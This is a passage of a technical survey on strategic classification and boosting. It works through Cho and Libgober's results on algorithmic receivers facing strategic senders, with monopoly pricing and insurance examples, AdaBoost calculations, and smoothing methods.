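- buying at everything up to 19.9, including 15, earns 0.0175;
- buying at 9.8 and at everything from 19.9 up, including 25, also earns 0.0175.

The buyer goes back to buying only at 9.8, and the seller earns about 3.41.

Against three cut-offs the seller needs a different distraction, since the buyer can now follow the whole four-price pattern. It can offer an occasional bargain in the high state that is worth more to the buyer than the slim margin at the top price. In one such plan (own calculation), the seller uses these prices:

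| State | Price and probability |
|---|---|
| Low | 9.8 (94%), 13 (3%), 18 (3%) |
| High | 16 (2%), 19.95 (93%), 25 (5%) |

The right response is to buy at 9.8, 16 and 19.95 and refuse the rest, which takes five cut-offs. With three cut-offs, the buyer does best to buy only at 9.8 and 16. The seller loses a little on the bargains because it has to serve everyone at 16, but it still earns about 3.32.

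Adding cut-offs therefore makes the seller's plan more elaborate without making it unprofitable. It also has a price for the receiver: a larger class is harder to search, and more flexible rules need more data. A designer who doesn't know how many prices the sender will use can't say in advance how many cut-offs are enough. (Boosting avoids having to fix the number, because it builds complex rules out of single cut-offs as the data require.)

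Some kinds of extra flexibility don't help at all. In Rubinstein's other version of the model, the seller splits the price into two parts, as a shop might list an item and a service fee separately. The limited buyers can apply any function to each part, but must then add the two results and compare the sum with a threshold. More sophisticated buyers can use functions of both parts together.

Call the parts "large" and "small". In the high state both are large. In the low state both are usually small, but sometimes one is large and the other small, and this is the trap. The buyer wants to accept when the parts match and refuse when they don't. For a sum of separate scores this is impossible. Let f₁ and f₂ be the functions for the two parts and a the threshold, with acceptance whenever the sum is below a. Accepting both matching offers requires

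f₁(large) + f₂(large) < a and f₁(small) + f₂(small) < a.

Refusing both mixed offers requires

f₁(large) + f₂(small) ≥ a and f₁(small) + f₂(large) ≥ a.

Adding the first pair gives a total below 2a, but adding the second pair gives the same four terms and a total of at least 2a. Both can't be true, so the buyer can't separate the trap from the good offers, however flexible f₁ and f₂ are. The same limit applies to any rule that scores each feature separately and adds up the points, as many credit scorecards do.

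### When a restriction works as a commitment

Simple rules can also help the buyer. Suppose the seller's cost is 5 in both states, and the good is still worth 10 or 20 (own calculation). A rational buyer who judges each offer on its merits will accept a price just below 15, the average value, if the seller charges it in both states, so the seller charges about 15 and keeps nearly all the gains from trade. A buyer who could commit to refusing anything above 5.01 would get the good for 5.01, because the seller would rather earn 0.01 than nothing.

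Cho and Libgober's Proposition 5.11 gives the general version. It assumes that the sender's gain from being accepted doesn't depend on the state and is concave in the action, which may have several dimensions, such as the terms of a contract. The actions at which the sender wants to be accepted then form a convex set. Through any point on the edge of this set, the receiver can draw a straight line, or a plane in higher dimensions, that touches the set only at its boundary. If the receiver accepts only offers on the line or on the side away from the set, the sender can do no better than offer the point where the line touches. A single linear cut-off can thus get the receiver the best terms that the sender would agree to. Cho and Libgober credit Gilboa and Samet (1989) with a similar observation about the advantages of restricted rules.

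This needs more than a small hypothesis class. The receiver has to know the sender's cost, because a cut-off of 5.01 leads to no trade if the cost is 6. It also has to hold the cut-off fixed. A learner that refits its cut-off to past payoffs would start to accept 14.9, because buying at that price is profitable on average. The proposition doesn't apply to the monopoly example, because the seller's cost changes with the state. Cho and Libgober use the result to argue that a designer should include at least the single cut-offs, and Proposition 5.12 shows the danger of including only those.

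Restricting the set of rules can also help a receiver who keeps refitting. The lender who retrains from a cut-off of 0.5 ends up at 0.6 with an error of 10 per cent. Suppose it removes every cut-off below 0.7 from its hypothesis class and starts at 0.7 (own calculation). After applicants respond, all those who reach 0.7 are qualified, so the lender has no reason to raise the cut-off, and it can't lower it. It stays at 0.7 with no errors, even if it picks the middle of a gap, which sent it into a cycle when all cut-offs were available. If one applicant in a hundred never games, the error is 0.2 per cent, and the lender still stays at 0.7.

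Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, study when a larger class of models can raise the learner's loss at equilibrium. They assume unlimited data, so overfitting plays no part. A larger class never raises the loss if the learner commits to a model first or if the environment doesn't react, because the learner can still choose any model from the smaller class. A larger class can raise the loss if the learner moves second or if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium.

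Their main theorem is that if the Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, the learner can restrict its class of models in a way that gives it a strictly lower loss at the new equilibrium. Here, "not Pareto optimal" means that some other pair of choices would lower the learner's loss without raising the opponent's. The theorem requires a game with a unique equilibrium, smooth losses that are jointly convex in both sides' choices, and an opponent whose best response shifts when the learner's model changes. The proof starts at the equilibrium and takes a small step towards models that would do better once the opponent had adjusted. Normally the learner would then move back, because its old model fits the opponent's new behaviour even better, so the restriction removes the models it would move back to.

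In zero-sum games one side's gain is the other's loss, so every equilibrium is Pareto optimal and the theorem doesn't apply. It therefore gives a designer who expects a pure adversary no reason to prefer a smaller class.

The proof uses the opponent's loss function to choose the restriction, much as the lender needs to know that applicants can add 0.2. The theorem shows that a better small class exists, but it doesn't show that small classes are usually better.

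The same paper gives three examples with varied effects. In one, agents object to the use of certain features. If the learner uses them, a fraction α of the data turns into random noise; otherwise, all the data are honest. Suppose there are two labels, and the error on honest data is 5 per cent with all features and 10 per cent without the disputed ones. Noise raises the error with all features to 5 + 45α per cent, so the smaller class of rules, which excludes the disputed features, has the lower error if α is more than one ninth (own calculation). The learner has to rule out these features in advance, because they always look useful on honest data.

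Another example is a game with 50 states in a row, where the learner earns more the further along the two players get. One of the learner's actions is always better for it in the short run, but the opponent moves on only if the learner doesn't choose that action too often. When the learner was forced to randomize more evenly, its payoff generally rose, though with some reversals. Handina and Mazumdar designed the payoffs to produce this effect, so the example is little evidence of how common the effect is.

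The remaining example is the regression game from Zrnic and colleagues, with the agents leading. If the learner fits a plain linear model, agents shift their features by 1 and the learner's loss is 0.5. Handina and Mazumdar add one feature, a bump that is large near the origin and fades quickly with distance. The larger model fits better for any given shift, and with a shift of 1 its loss would be about 0.2 (own calculation from the paper's formulas). But the bump makes small shifts less rewarding, so the agents shift by about 3.4, where the bump hardly improves the fit, and the learner's loss rises to 0.78. They found this equilibrium numerically, for shifts in a single direction. The result also depends on which feature the learner adds, since adding a constant term enlarges the class too but removes the harm from the shift.

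### The set of rules after agents respond

In the model where agents alter their features at a cost, the designer also has to consider how a rule will work after they have done so. For example, a lender might refuse only scores between 0.5 and 0.6. If applicants can add up to 0.2 to their scores, everyone in that band moves above it and the lender refuses nobody (own calculation). The same happens with any refusal band narrower than 0.2 that has accepted scores on both sides, so many different rules lead to the same decisions.

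*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) studies this in general. Linear classifiers remain linear after agents respond, so a problem that one could solve without gaming remains solvable in principle. With non-linear classifiers, some decision boundaries become impossible to produce, and infinitely many original classifiers can lead to the same effective one. The range of rules in a class is therefore a poor guide to what the class can do once agents respond. For example, the extra cut-offs that let a buyer avoid Rubinstein's trap might achieve nothing for a lender whose applicants can change their features enough to get past the gap between cut-offs.

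A designer who can't work out the best class in advance could try several. Handina and Mazumdar propose an algorithm that plays each candidate class for a while, estimates its loss at equilibrium and drops those that are clearly worse. The number of interactions it needs is roughly proportional to the number of classes and inversely proportional to the gap between the best class and the runner-up. The guarantee assumes that the other side also learns by gradient descent, with step sizes that shrink on a set schedule, so it doesn't cover a seller who plans its prices around the buyer's hypothesis class.

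## Combining simple rules so that the sender gains nothing by deviating

A designer can use boosting to avoid the seller's trap while keeping the class of single cut-offs. The receiver fits one cut-off after another to the same data, each time giving more weight to the prices it has been getting wrong, and then decides by a weighted vote of all the cut-offs. Cho and Libgober prove that the sender's best long-run plan against such a receiver is the one it would use against a fully rational receiver. The result holds for a particular game and under conditions that matter in practice.

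### The algorithm game

The game starts with a random draw of the environment. One possible environment is that a good is worth 10 or 20 with equal probability. Only the sender sees which environment was drawn. The sender then commits to a strategy σ, and at the same time the receiver commits to an algorithm that turns any record of past periods into a classifier. The receiver is like a sales platform that wants one algorithm for many different products.

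Neither side makes any further choices. In each period, a new state arises independently of earlier ones. The strategy produces an action, the current classifier produces a decision, and the algorithm adds the action and the resulting payoffs to its data. Each side's overall payoff is its average payoff per period as the number of periods goes to infinity, so losses in the first million periods do not affect it.

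Cho and Libgober write y^R(σ, p) for the rational label of action p under strategy σ, and σ^R for the sender's best strategy against a receiver who knows the strategy and always takes the rational decision. In the monopoly example from the previous section, σ^R is to charge 10 in the low state and 20 in the high state. An algorithm PAC-learns the rational label if, for every strategy σ and every ε > 0, there is a time after which its decision differs from y^R(σ, p) with probability below ε. This is weaker than ordinary PAC learning, which fixes one sample size for all distributions, because the time may depend on the sender's strategy.

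### Why learning the rational label is enough

By Proposition 5.1, if an algorithm PAC-learns the rational label, then σ^R and that algorithm form a Nash equilibrium. Whatever strategy the sender commits to, the receiver's decisions end up matching those of a rational receiver who knows that strategy. The sender's long-run average payoff is therefore what it would earn against the rational receiver, which σ^R maximizes by definition. The receiver can't improve either, since no decision rule beats the rational one against σ^R.

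In the monopoly example, boosting makes no difference as long as the seller charges 10 and 20, but it changes what the seller would earn from other prices. The three-price strategy earned about 3.47 per buyer per period when most buyers had only one cut-off. If those buyers learn to buy at 9.8 and 19.9 and refuse 15, the seller has to serve everyone in the high state, at an average cost of 20.4, and its profit drops to 2.03. The seller then does better by returning to 10 and 20, which earns 2.5 (own calculation).

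The cut-off buyers end up slightly worse off than with the trap, because the proposition guarantees the outcome of rational play and a rational buyer in this market has no bargaining power.

The sender "best-responds" only by picking one fixed strategy with the algorithm in mind. It can't adjust to what the algorithm has learned so far. Suppose the sender is a seller who can adjust, and all buyers keep a running total of what buying at 15 would have earned them and buy at 15 unless the total is negative. While the total is zero, the seller waits for the low state and charges 15. All buyers pay 15 for a good worth 10, and the total falls to −5. The seller then waits for the high state and charges 15 again. Nobody buys, but the buyers record that they would have gained 5, so the total returns to zero and the seller can start over. In the other periods it charges 10 in the low state and a price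 that nobody will pay in the high state. Its average profit is 3.75 instead of 2.5, and the buyers lose 1.25 per period (own calculation). Although 15 is a fair price on average, every sale at 15 happens in the low state. A seller with a fixed strategy can't do this, because the state in which it charges 15 can't depend on the buyers' running total.

### Rules that always beat guessing

Boosting needs a weakly learnable hypothesis class. With two possible decisions, this means that for some fixed g > 0, however we distribute weight over the sender's actions, some rule in the class has a weighted error of at most ½ − g. Random guessing has an expected error of ½, so this rule beats guessing by at least g.

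The right decisions are to buy at 9.8, refuse at 15 and buy at 19.9. "Buy only at 9.8" is wrong only at 19.9, "buy only at 19.9" is wrong only at 9.8, and "always buy" is wrong only at 15. For any weights on the prices, the errors of the three rules add up to 1, so at least one rule has an error of at most 1/3. The edge is therefore at least 1/6, and it is exactly 1/6 when the weights are equal, so no larger edge is guaranteed (own calculation).

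Cho and Libgober's Proposition 5.6 covers any finite set of actions, including actions with several dimensions, such as contracts. A "cut-off" here is a straight line or plane that divides the space in two. For any weighting, either "always accept" or "always reject" has an error of at most ½. A cut-off can separate an action at the outer edge of the set from all the others, so a single rule can get that action right and apply the better constant decision to the rest, which is strictly better than guessing. This advantage can't shrink towards zero as the weights vary, because then some limiting set of weights would leave no advantage, which the same construction rules out.

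The proof needs both rules that buy at or below a cut-off and rules that buy at or above one. Suppose a designer allows only rules of the form "buy at or below t", perhaps because it seems unreasonable to accept a high price after refusing a lower one. With half the weight on 15 and half on 19.9, every such rule then has an error of at least ½, so none has an edge (own calculation). Combining these rules by vote doesn't help, because the vote also becomes less willing to buy as the price rises.

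When offers have several parts, the lines must also be free to slant. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) describes decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a single threshold, as the standard simple rules for boosting. In Rubinstein's two-part version of the trap, every stump has an error of exactly ½ if the four combinations of large and small parts have equal weight. A weighted vote of stumps only adds a score for one part to a score for the other, so it can't get all four right either. A slanted line can cut off one corner and get three of the four right (own calculation). A designer who uses an off-the-shelf booster with stumps therefore doesn't have the guarantee for contracts that Cho and Libgober prove for slanted cut-offs.

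### AdaBoost on three prices

The algorithm that Cho and Libgober use is AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s. Suppose for now that the receiver knows the rational label of each price. Write the label as y(p) = +1 for "buy" and −1 for "refuse", and start with equal weights d₁(p) = 1/G on the G prices in use. Each round k has four steps:

1. Find the rule h_k with the lowest weighted error, and call that error ε_k. If it is zero, stop and use this rule.
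2. Give the rule a vote of α_k = ½ ln((1 − ε_k)/ε_k), so more accurate rules count for more.
3. Multiply the weight of each price by e^(−α_k) if the rule got it right and by e^(α_k) if it got it wrong.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The final decision at p is the sign of F(p) = α₁h₁(p) + α₂h₂(p) + … . The update puts exactly half of the new weight on the prices that the latest rule misclassified. Under the new weights, that rule does no better than random guessing, so the next round has to find a different one.

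For the prices 9.8, 15 and 19.9, three rounds are enough (own calculation):

| Round | Weights on 9.8, 15, 19.9 | Rule | Wrong at | Error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Buy only at 9.8 | 19.9 | 1/3 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | Buy only at 19.9 | 9.8 | 1/4 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | Always buy | 15 | 1/6 | 0.805 |

At 9.8 the votes add up to 0.347 − 0.549 + 0.805 = 0.602, so the receiver buys. At 15 they add up to −0.347 − 0.549 + 0.805 = −0.091, so it refuses. At 19.9 they add up to −0.347 + 0.549 + 0.805 = 1.007, so it buys. Several rules tie in the first two rounds, but breaking the ties differently also classifies all three prices correctly.

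The general guarantee follows from the weights. If the vote is wrong at p, then y(p)F(p) is zero or negative, so e^(−y(p)F(p)) is at least 1. The share of prices with a wrong decision is therefore no more than the average of e^(−y(p)F(p)) over all prices. This average equals the product of the factors by which the algorithm rescaled the weights, and each factor is

2√(ε_k(1 − ε_k)) ≤ √(1 − 4g²) ≤ e^(−2g²).

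After K rounds, the share of wrong decisions is at most e^(−2g²K). There are G prices, so once this bound is below 1/G, there can be no mistakes. This gives Proposition 5.2: a receiver that knows the rational labels can PAC-learn with AdaBoost, and the sender then has no better strategy than σ^R.

The bound counts each price once, however rarely the sender uses it. That suits a receiver who faces traps, because a price that appears in only half a per cent of low-state periods starts with as much weight as one that appears every other day.

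### Inferring the right decision from past payoffs

Cho and Libgober's algorithm estimates the rational label by keeping a running total of how much more accepting at p would have earned in the past than rejecting. If the total is zero or more, the estimate is "accept"; otherwise it is "reject". The algorithm needs only the sign of this total, so the designer doesn't have to know what the good is worth or how likely each state is.

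The insurance policy introduced at the start costs 25 and pays out 100 after a loss. If the company proposes it on all routes, a loss occurs in 20 per cent of periods, so the insurer should accept. The running total has the wrong sign if losses have occurred in more than a quarter of the periods so far. The chance of that is 32 per cent after 10 proposals, 9 per cent after 100, and certainly below 1 per cent after 624 (own calculation).

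AdaBoost needs more than estimates that are right eventually. Cho and Libgober require a large-deviation property, which means that the probability of a wrong label after t periods must fall at least as fast as e^(−λt) for some λ > 0. Averages of independent outcomes normally have this property. For the insurance policy, λ is 0.0074. (The paper prints the inequality in this condition the wrong way round, as it does in its two-decision definition of weak learnability, but the proofs use the versions given here.)

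Proposition 5.10 states that, for a sender who mixes over G actions, the probability of a wrong decision also falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on G. In the proof, all estimated labels are eventually very likely to be correct, and the algorithm then behaves like ordinary AdaBoost with unusual starting weights, left over from the period when some labels were wrong. These weights only multiply the error bound by a constant, so the bound still falls exponentially. Together with Proposition 5.1, this gives the main result, Proposition 5.3. If the receiver always has a strictly best decision, the algorithm with estimated labels PAC-learns the rational label, and the sender's ordinary equilibrium strategy is a best response to the algorithm.

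With finitely many prices, the receiver doesn't need boosting to PAC-learn the rational label. It already has an estimated label for each price, so it can look up the label in a table and act on it, which doesn't require weak learnability. Proposition 5.3 is therefore best read as showing that a receiver that can only fit cut-offs loses nothing in the long run, provided it can combine them. Boosting has a practical advantage over a table when new prices appear, because a vote of cut-offs gives a decision for every price, though the proposition doesn't guarantee that this decision is right.

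### When the receiver is indifferent

The main result requires one decision to be strictly best because otherwise the labels may never settle. If accepting and rejecting are equally good on average, the running total keeps crossing zero. The receiver loses nothing by switching between the two, but the sender may gain from it.

Learning is also slower near indifference. If the shipping company proposes the policy on all risky routes and 40 per cent of the safe ones, a loss occurs in 24.3 per cent of the periods with a proposal. The insurer should still accept, but reaching 99 per cent confidence now takes about 33,000 proposals instead of 624 (own calculation). The rate λ falls to zero as the sender's strategy approaches indifference. Cho and Libgober argue that λ can be the same for all strategies, but this is true only for strategies that keep a given distance from indifference. Propositions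 5.1 and 5.3 still hold because they let the waiting time depend on the strategy, though this makes them less reassuring for a receiver with a deadline.

Cho and Libgober deal with exact indifference case by case. A company that wants insurance strictly prefers to have its offer accepted, so it does better to ask for a slightly smaller payout, which leaves the insurer no longer indifferent. For the monopoly, Lemma 6.2 shows that the seller has no reason to charge any price above 10 at which buyers are willing to buy. Suppose a fraction q of the periods with such a price are in the high state. Buyers will pay at most 10 + 10q, and serving all the buyers costs 5(1 − q) + 20.4q on average, so the seller's profit is at most 5 − 5.4q. The seller would earn more, 5 − 5q, by charging 10 in the low-state periods and making no sale in the others (own calculation with the earlier numbers).

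This argument assumes that both kinds of buyer buy at that price, but the algorithm may not buy when it is indifferent. Suppose the seller charges 19.5 in every high-state period and in one of every 19 low-state periods, and 10 otherwise. The good is then worth exactly 19.5 on average when the price is 19.5. If rational buyers buy when indifferent and the algorithm's running total is negative about half the time, the seller often sells at 19.5 to rational buyers only, as it wanted. Its profit is then about 2.95, more than the 2.5 it earns from σ^R (own calculation).

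The designer can close this gap by changing the tie-break. For example, the algorithm could reject only if the total after n observations is below −n^0.6. At exact indifference, the total is typically of the order of √n, so the algorithm almost always accepts in the long run and the lemma applies. If accepting loses money, the total falls in proportion to n and soon drops below that threshold. So the result for the monopoly probably stands, but it depends on the tie-break, which the paper leaves open.

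The paper has no later version that might settle such points. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists the 2021 working paper on its *Jonathan Libgober* page without a revision or a journal publication. *Learning Underspecified Models* (Cho and Libgober, 2022), which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025, studies a different problem, in which a monopolist has to learn the demand for its product.

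### Payoffs the receiver never sees

The running total includes what the receiver would have earned from the decision it didn't take. This is reasonable for an insurer who hears about every shipwreck, including those of ships it declined to insure, but less so for a lender, who doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Suppose the insurer learns only from the policies it accepts, and stops accepting a policy once its total on that policy is negative. It then gets no more data about the policy and never accepts it again. The policy with a 20 per cent chance of a loss is profitable, but a single early loss is enough to make the insurer stop, and the probability that it eventually stops accepting this policy is 75 per cent (own calculation).

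Cho and Libgober mention the remedy only in a footnote, where they say the receiver can experiment by occasionally accepting an offer that its data suggest it should reject. If the receiver experiments less and less often but never stops, the experiments would not lower its long-run average payoff. But the paper doesn't work out such a scheme, and the sender would choose its strategy knowing that the receiver experiments. Proposition 5.3 assumes a receiver with better feedback than a designer who sees only the payoffs of accepted offers.

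### Labels that stay noisy

Cho and Libgober acknowledge that their approach may fail if the noise in the labels doesn't shrink. In their model, averaging removes this noise. Suppose an insurer skipped the averaging and gave AdaBoost every past period as a separate example, labeled "accept" if there was no loss and "reject" if there was one. The same policy could then appear with both labels. If the weights were split equally between the two labels, every rule would have an error of exactly ½, however complex, so weak learnability would fail (own calculation).

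AdaBoost handles such data badly because it keeps raising the weight of examples it gets wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) explains that a good classifier is still good after a few labels are flipped at random, but the flipped examples draw AdaBoost away from it. AdaBoost minimizes the average of e^(−yF), a convex function that penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates a theorem of Long and Servedio about all functions of this general kind, including the one behind LogitBoost, which penalizes such mistakes less heavily. For any such function and any fixed rate of random label flips below one half, there are learning problems on which minimizing the function gives no useful accuracy.

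The theorem shows that no convex booster of this kind is safe against noise on every problem, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes many papers that cite the theorem against convex boosting in general, and re-examines that reading. Worst cases still deserve more attention than usual in a strategic setting, because the sender chooses the problem.

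Noise can persist even if the receiver averages. If a seller almost never repeats a price, the buyer sees only one outcome per price and has nothing to average, unless the buyer groups or blurs nearby prices. Mistakes in the records may leave the sign of the average unchanged if they are rare and unrelated to the payoffs, but when the buyer is nearly indifferent, a small bias in the records is enough to reverse it.

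Recent work on agnostic boosting makes no assumptions about how the labels arise. In *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to the noise-free one, then filter the resulting classifiers by how decisive their votes are. This takes much less data than earlier methods. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs close to the minimum possible amount of data and runs in time polynomial in the sample size when the problem's other parameters are fixed.

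These results can't directly replace AdaBoost in Proposition 5.3. An agnostic learner is designed to do nearly as well as the best rule in some reference class, but Proposition 5.1 requires decisions that match the rational label for every strategy the sender might choose. If the reference class doesn't contain the rational rule for some strategy, the sender may again profit from using it.

### More than two decisions

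An employer who sets a wage has more than two options, and with more than two options, rules that beat a random guess can't always be combined into an accurate one. Cho and Libgober (2021), in *Iterative Weak Learnability and Multi-Class AdaBoost*, repeat an example from Mukherjee and Schapire with two observations, a and b, and three labels. The right label is 1 for a and 2 for b, and the only rules are "always 1" and "always 2". However the observations are weighted, one of these rules is right at least half the time, which beats the one third expected from random guessing. But any vote between the rules gives a and b the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

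When there are more than two possible decisions, the main paper uses the method from Mukherjee and Schapire's *A theory of multiclass boosting* (2011). This method also reduces mistakes at an exponential rate, but the designer must know the edge g in advance to set the size of each step.

The companion paper avoids this by requiring better accuracy than guessing within every subset of two or more labels. The example fails this test for labels 1 and 2, where the guaranteed accuracy is exactly one half. Single cut-offs that can assign any label to either side pass it. The algorithm then eliminates labels in stages. In each stage, it runs a version of AdaBoost and, for each observation, drops at least one label that the votes count against. It repeats this with the remaining labels until only one is left. The number of stages is at most the number of labels or the number of observations, whichever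 is smaller. The probability of dropping a correct label falls exponentially with the length of a stage.

*Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes more generally when weak rules can become strong. With k labels and equally costly mistakes, there are thresholds at error rates of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to (k − 1)/k. If a learner guarantees an error between two thresholds, boosting can reduce it to the lower one, but that guarantee alone isn't enough to reduce it further. In the example above, the guaranteed error is 1/2, which is better than guessing among three labels but still too high for boosting to reach zero.

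They also allow mistakes to have different costs. If a wrong acceptance costs w₊ and a wrong rejection costs w₋, the threshold for two decisions is w₊w₋/(w₊ + w₋). Any guaranteed average loss below the threshold can be boosted, and any other can be achieved by tossing a suitably biased coin. Suppose a wrong purchase costs 5, as it does at a price of 15, and a wrong refusal costs 0.1, as it does at 19.9. The threshold is then 0.098, because a buyer who refuses at random 98 per cent of the time never loses more than that on average (own calculation). A rule that can't guarantee a lower average loss has learned nothing, even though 0.098 is small compared with a possible loss of 5.

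### How long the receiver needs

The speed of boosting depends on the edge, and the sender can make the edge small. Suppose the sender uses an odd number G of prices, and the right decisions alternate: buy, refuse, buy and so on. With equal weights on the prices, the best single cut-off gets one more price right than wrong, so its edge is 1/(2G). No other weighting makes the edge smaller. AdaBoost's bound guarantees no mistakes after about 2G² ln G rounds, which is 20 rounds for 3 prices and about 94,000 for 101 (own calculation).

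The number of prices matters less than how often the right decision changes as the price rises. For example, if the buyer should accept the lowest 50 of 101 prices and refuse the rest, one cut-off is enough. With s changes, the guaranteed edge is 1/(2s) if s is odd and 1/(2(s + 1)) if s is even (own calculation). Cho and Libgober state the speed in terms of G because a sender with G prices can create at most G − 1 changes.

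The bound can be far too pessimistic. In the worked example it was 20 rounds, but the algorithm took only 3. For 101 alternating prices, the receiver needs at least 100 rounds, because each round adds at most one cut-off, and at most 94,000. In Cho and Libgober's version, the algorithm adds one rule per period, so with one period a day, 94,000 rounds would take more than 250 years. But a receiver with a fast computer could run thousands of rounds overnight on the data it has. It would then be limited more by the number of times it has seen each price, which computing power can't increase.

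Other boosting methods need fewer rounds. A classical result shows that some problems require on the order of 1/g² rounds, whatever the algorithm, but it uses rules from a complicated class. For simple classes, such as single cut-offs, *Boosting Simple Learners* (Alon, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method whose number of rounds is proportional to 1/g, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their method lists all pairs of examples with opposite labels and looks for rules that classify the two members of a pair differently. After each round, it crosses off the pairs that the new rule separates and gives more weight to examples that belong to many of the remaining pairs. Once every pair is separated, some way of combining the rules must classify all the examples correctly. This combination may have to be more complicated than a vote, and Alon and colleagues prove that votes alone can't achieve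 the same improvement in speed.

| Alternating prices | Edge g | AdaBoost rounds | Rounds to separate all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 20 | 41 |
| 11 | 1/22 | 581 | 207 |
| 101 | 1/202 | about 94,000 | about 2,800 |

The theorems guarantee that these numbers of rounds are enough, with 99 per cent probability in the last column (own calculation). For a handful of prices, AdaBoost has both the better guarantee and the simpler classifier. The newer method has the advantage when the sender's pattern is elaborate, but the receiver must then also find the rule for combining the results.

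The amount of data needed depends on the edge in a different way. da Cunha and colleagues consider the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way if each labelling has to leave a given edge g. For cut-offs on a single feature, this number is of order 1/g. They prove that it determines how many examples a booster needs, up to a constant factor in the edge. They also prove that a practical algorithm can learn from that number of examples by running AdaBoost on many random resamples of the data and combining the results by vote. A buyer who looks at a single price therefore needs a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/g, whereas the standard worst-case bound grows as 1/g².

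Offers with more terms allow the sender more points. For stumps on d features, the number of points grows roughly in proportion to √d as long as d is below about 1/g². A contract with 100 terms therefore allows about ten times as many points as a single price with the same edge, and requires about ten times as much data. This assumes correct labels, so a strategic receiver also needs enough past periods for each label to get its sign right.

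A sender can always increase G, and with a continuous range of prices G has no upper limit. Cho and Libgober consider the gains from this limited, because the algorithm eventually learns any fixed strategy with finitely many prices. That holds for averages over an infinite future, but a seller who expects to be in the market for five years may well prefer a strategy that takes its customers six years to learn.

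## Smoothing the data, the response or the decision

A seller who spreads its prices over ever more points can delay a boosting receiver for as long as it likes, unless the receiver stops treating every price as separate. Blurring the data in this way is one kind of smoothing. Two others have little to do with it. An analyst can assume that agents aim imprecisely, which removes sudden jumps in how a population responds to a classifier. And a receiver can accept people with a probability that rises gradually with their score, so that a small improvement no longer decides everything. (A penalty on parameter size, which can steady retraining, smooths the learner's objective instead.)

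### Grouping nearby actions

Cho and Libgober suggest two ways to smooth the data. The simpler one divides the range of each part of an offer into intervals of equal width, so each offer falls into one cell of a grid. The receiver records whether accepting or rejecting has given a higher payoff in each cell, and boosts over cells instead of individual offers. If prices run from 10 to 20 and cells are half a unit wide, there are 20 cells, and the right decision can change at most 19 times. AdaBoost's bound is then about 2,200 rounds, however many prices the seller uses. But an offer with five terms, each divided into 20 intervals, has 3.2 million cells, and the receiver will have no data for most of them (own calculation).

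The seller in the monopoly example can also exploit cells. Suppose the buyers who aren't fully rational boost over cells one unit wide (own calculation). The seller charges 19.9 when the good is worth 20. When the good is worth 10, the seller usually charges 9.99, but charges 19.1 in 1.2 per cent of cases. The prices 19.1 and 19.9 share a cell, and the rare loss of 9.1 at 19.1 outweighs the frequent gain of 0.1 at 19.9, so the boosting buyers refuse every price in that cell. Rational buyers still buy at 19.9. The seller earns about 3.65 per buyer per period, compared with 2.5 when all buyers are rational.

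Making the cells narrower doesn't help if their width stays fixed, because the seller can move the two prices closer together. Only cells that shrink as data accumulate will eventually separate all the prices in a fixed strategy. Cho and Libgober acknowledge that nearby actions can differ greatly in payoff, and that over a fixed period the algorithm may group too many of them together.

### Adding noise and ignoring rare actions

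Their other method shifts each recorded action by a small random amount. For a single price, the shift z has the density

φ(z) = (1/(Kh)) · exp(−1/(1 − (z/h)²)) for z between −h and h,

and zero elsewhere. The constant K, about 0.444, makes the total probability 1 (own calculation). The width h shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. This curve has no corners or jumps, even at −h and h, and the distribution of recorded prices inherits its smoothness whatever the seller does.

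Noise alone isn't enough. Cho and Libgober give the example of a sender who chooses prices near zero with densities proportional to

p(1 + sin(1/p)) in the good state and p(1 − sin(1/p)) in the bad state.

If the states are equally likely, the probability of the good state at price p is (1 + sin(1/p))/2. It is 1 when 1/p equals (2n + ½)π and 0 when 1/p equals (2n + 3/2)π, for any whole number n. (The paper gives the same points for both probabilities.) The more likely state changes 28 times between prices of 0.1 and 0.01, and another 287 times between 0.01 and 0.001 (own calculation). Noise of any fixed width therefore mixes prices that require opposite decisions. The lowest prices are also the rarest, so records shifted there from more common prices nearby far outnumber the records that were already there.

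The receiver therefore doesn't try to learn about rare actions. It estimates the density at p from the share of past prices within a small distance δ of p. If that share is below 2δk, the estimated density is below a cut-off k, and the receiver takes a safe default action, such as refusing. With δ = 0.05 and k = 0.1, it refuses a price if less than 1 per cent of past prices were within 0.05 of it (own calculation). Like h, k shrinks as data accumulate.

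Proposition 5.13 concerns ε-rational decisions, whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. Suppose an algorithm can PAC-learn such decisions against senders with finitely many actions. Then some choice of noise and cut-off preserves this ability against senders whose strategies are either discrete or continuous with a bounded density. The proof has three steps:

1. The noise limits how steeply the recorded density can change, and the cut-off keeps it away from zero. The probability of a state θ, given the price, then has a slope of at most D · P(θ) · (1/k + M/k²), where D is the steepest slope of φ, P(θ) is the prior probability of θ and M is an upper limit on the density. This holds for every strategy. A price at which accepting clearly pays and one at which it clearly loses must therefore be some minimum distance apart. The right decision changes only finitely often, and single cut-offs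 keep a fixed edge over guessing.
2. For a fixed k, a small enough h makes the expected payoff in the noisy records close to the true one wherever the density is at least k. A decision that is nearly best for the noisy records is then nearly best for the real prices.
3. Prices with a density below k have a total probability of at most k times the length of the price range. For prices between 10 and 20 and k = 0.01, the receiver ignores at most 10 per cent of periods (own calculation), which also limits how often a seller can profit from the default.

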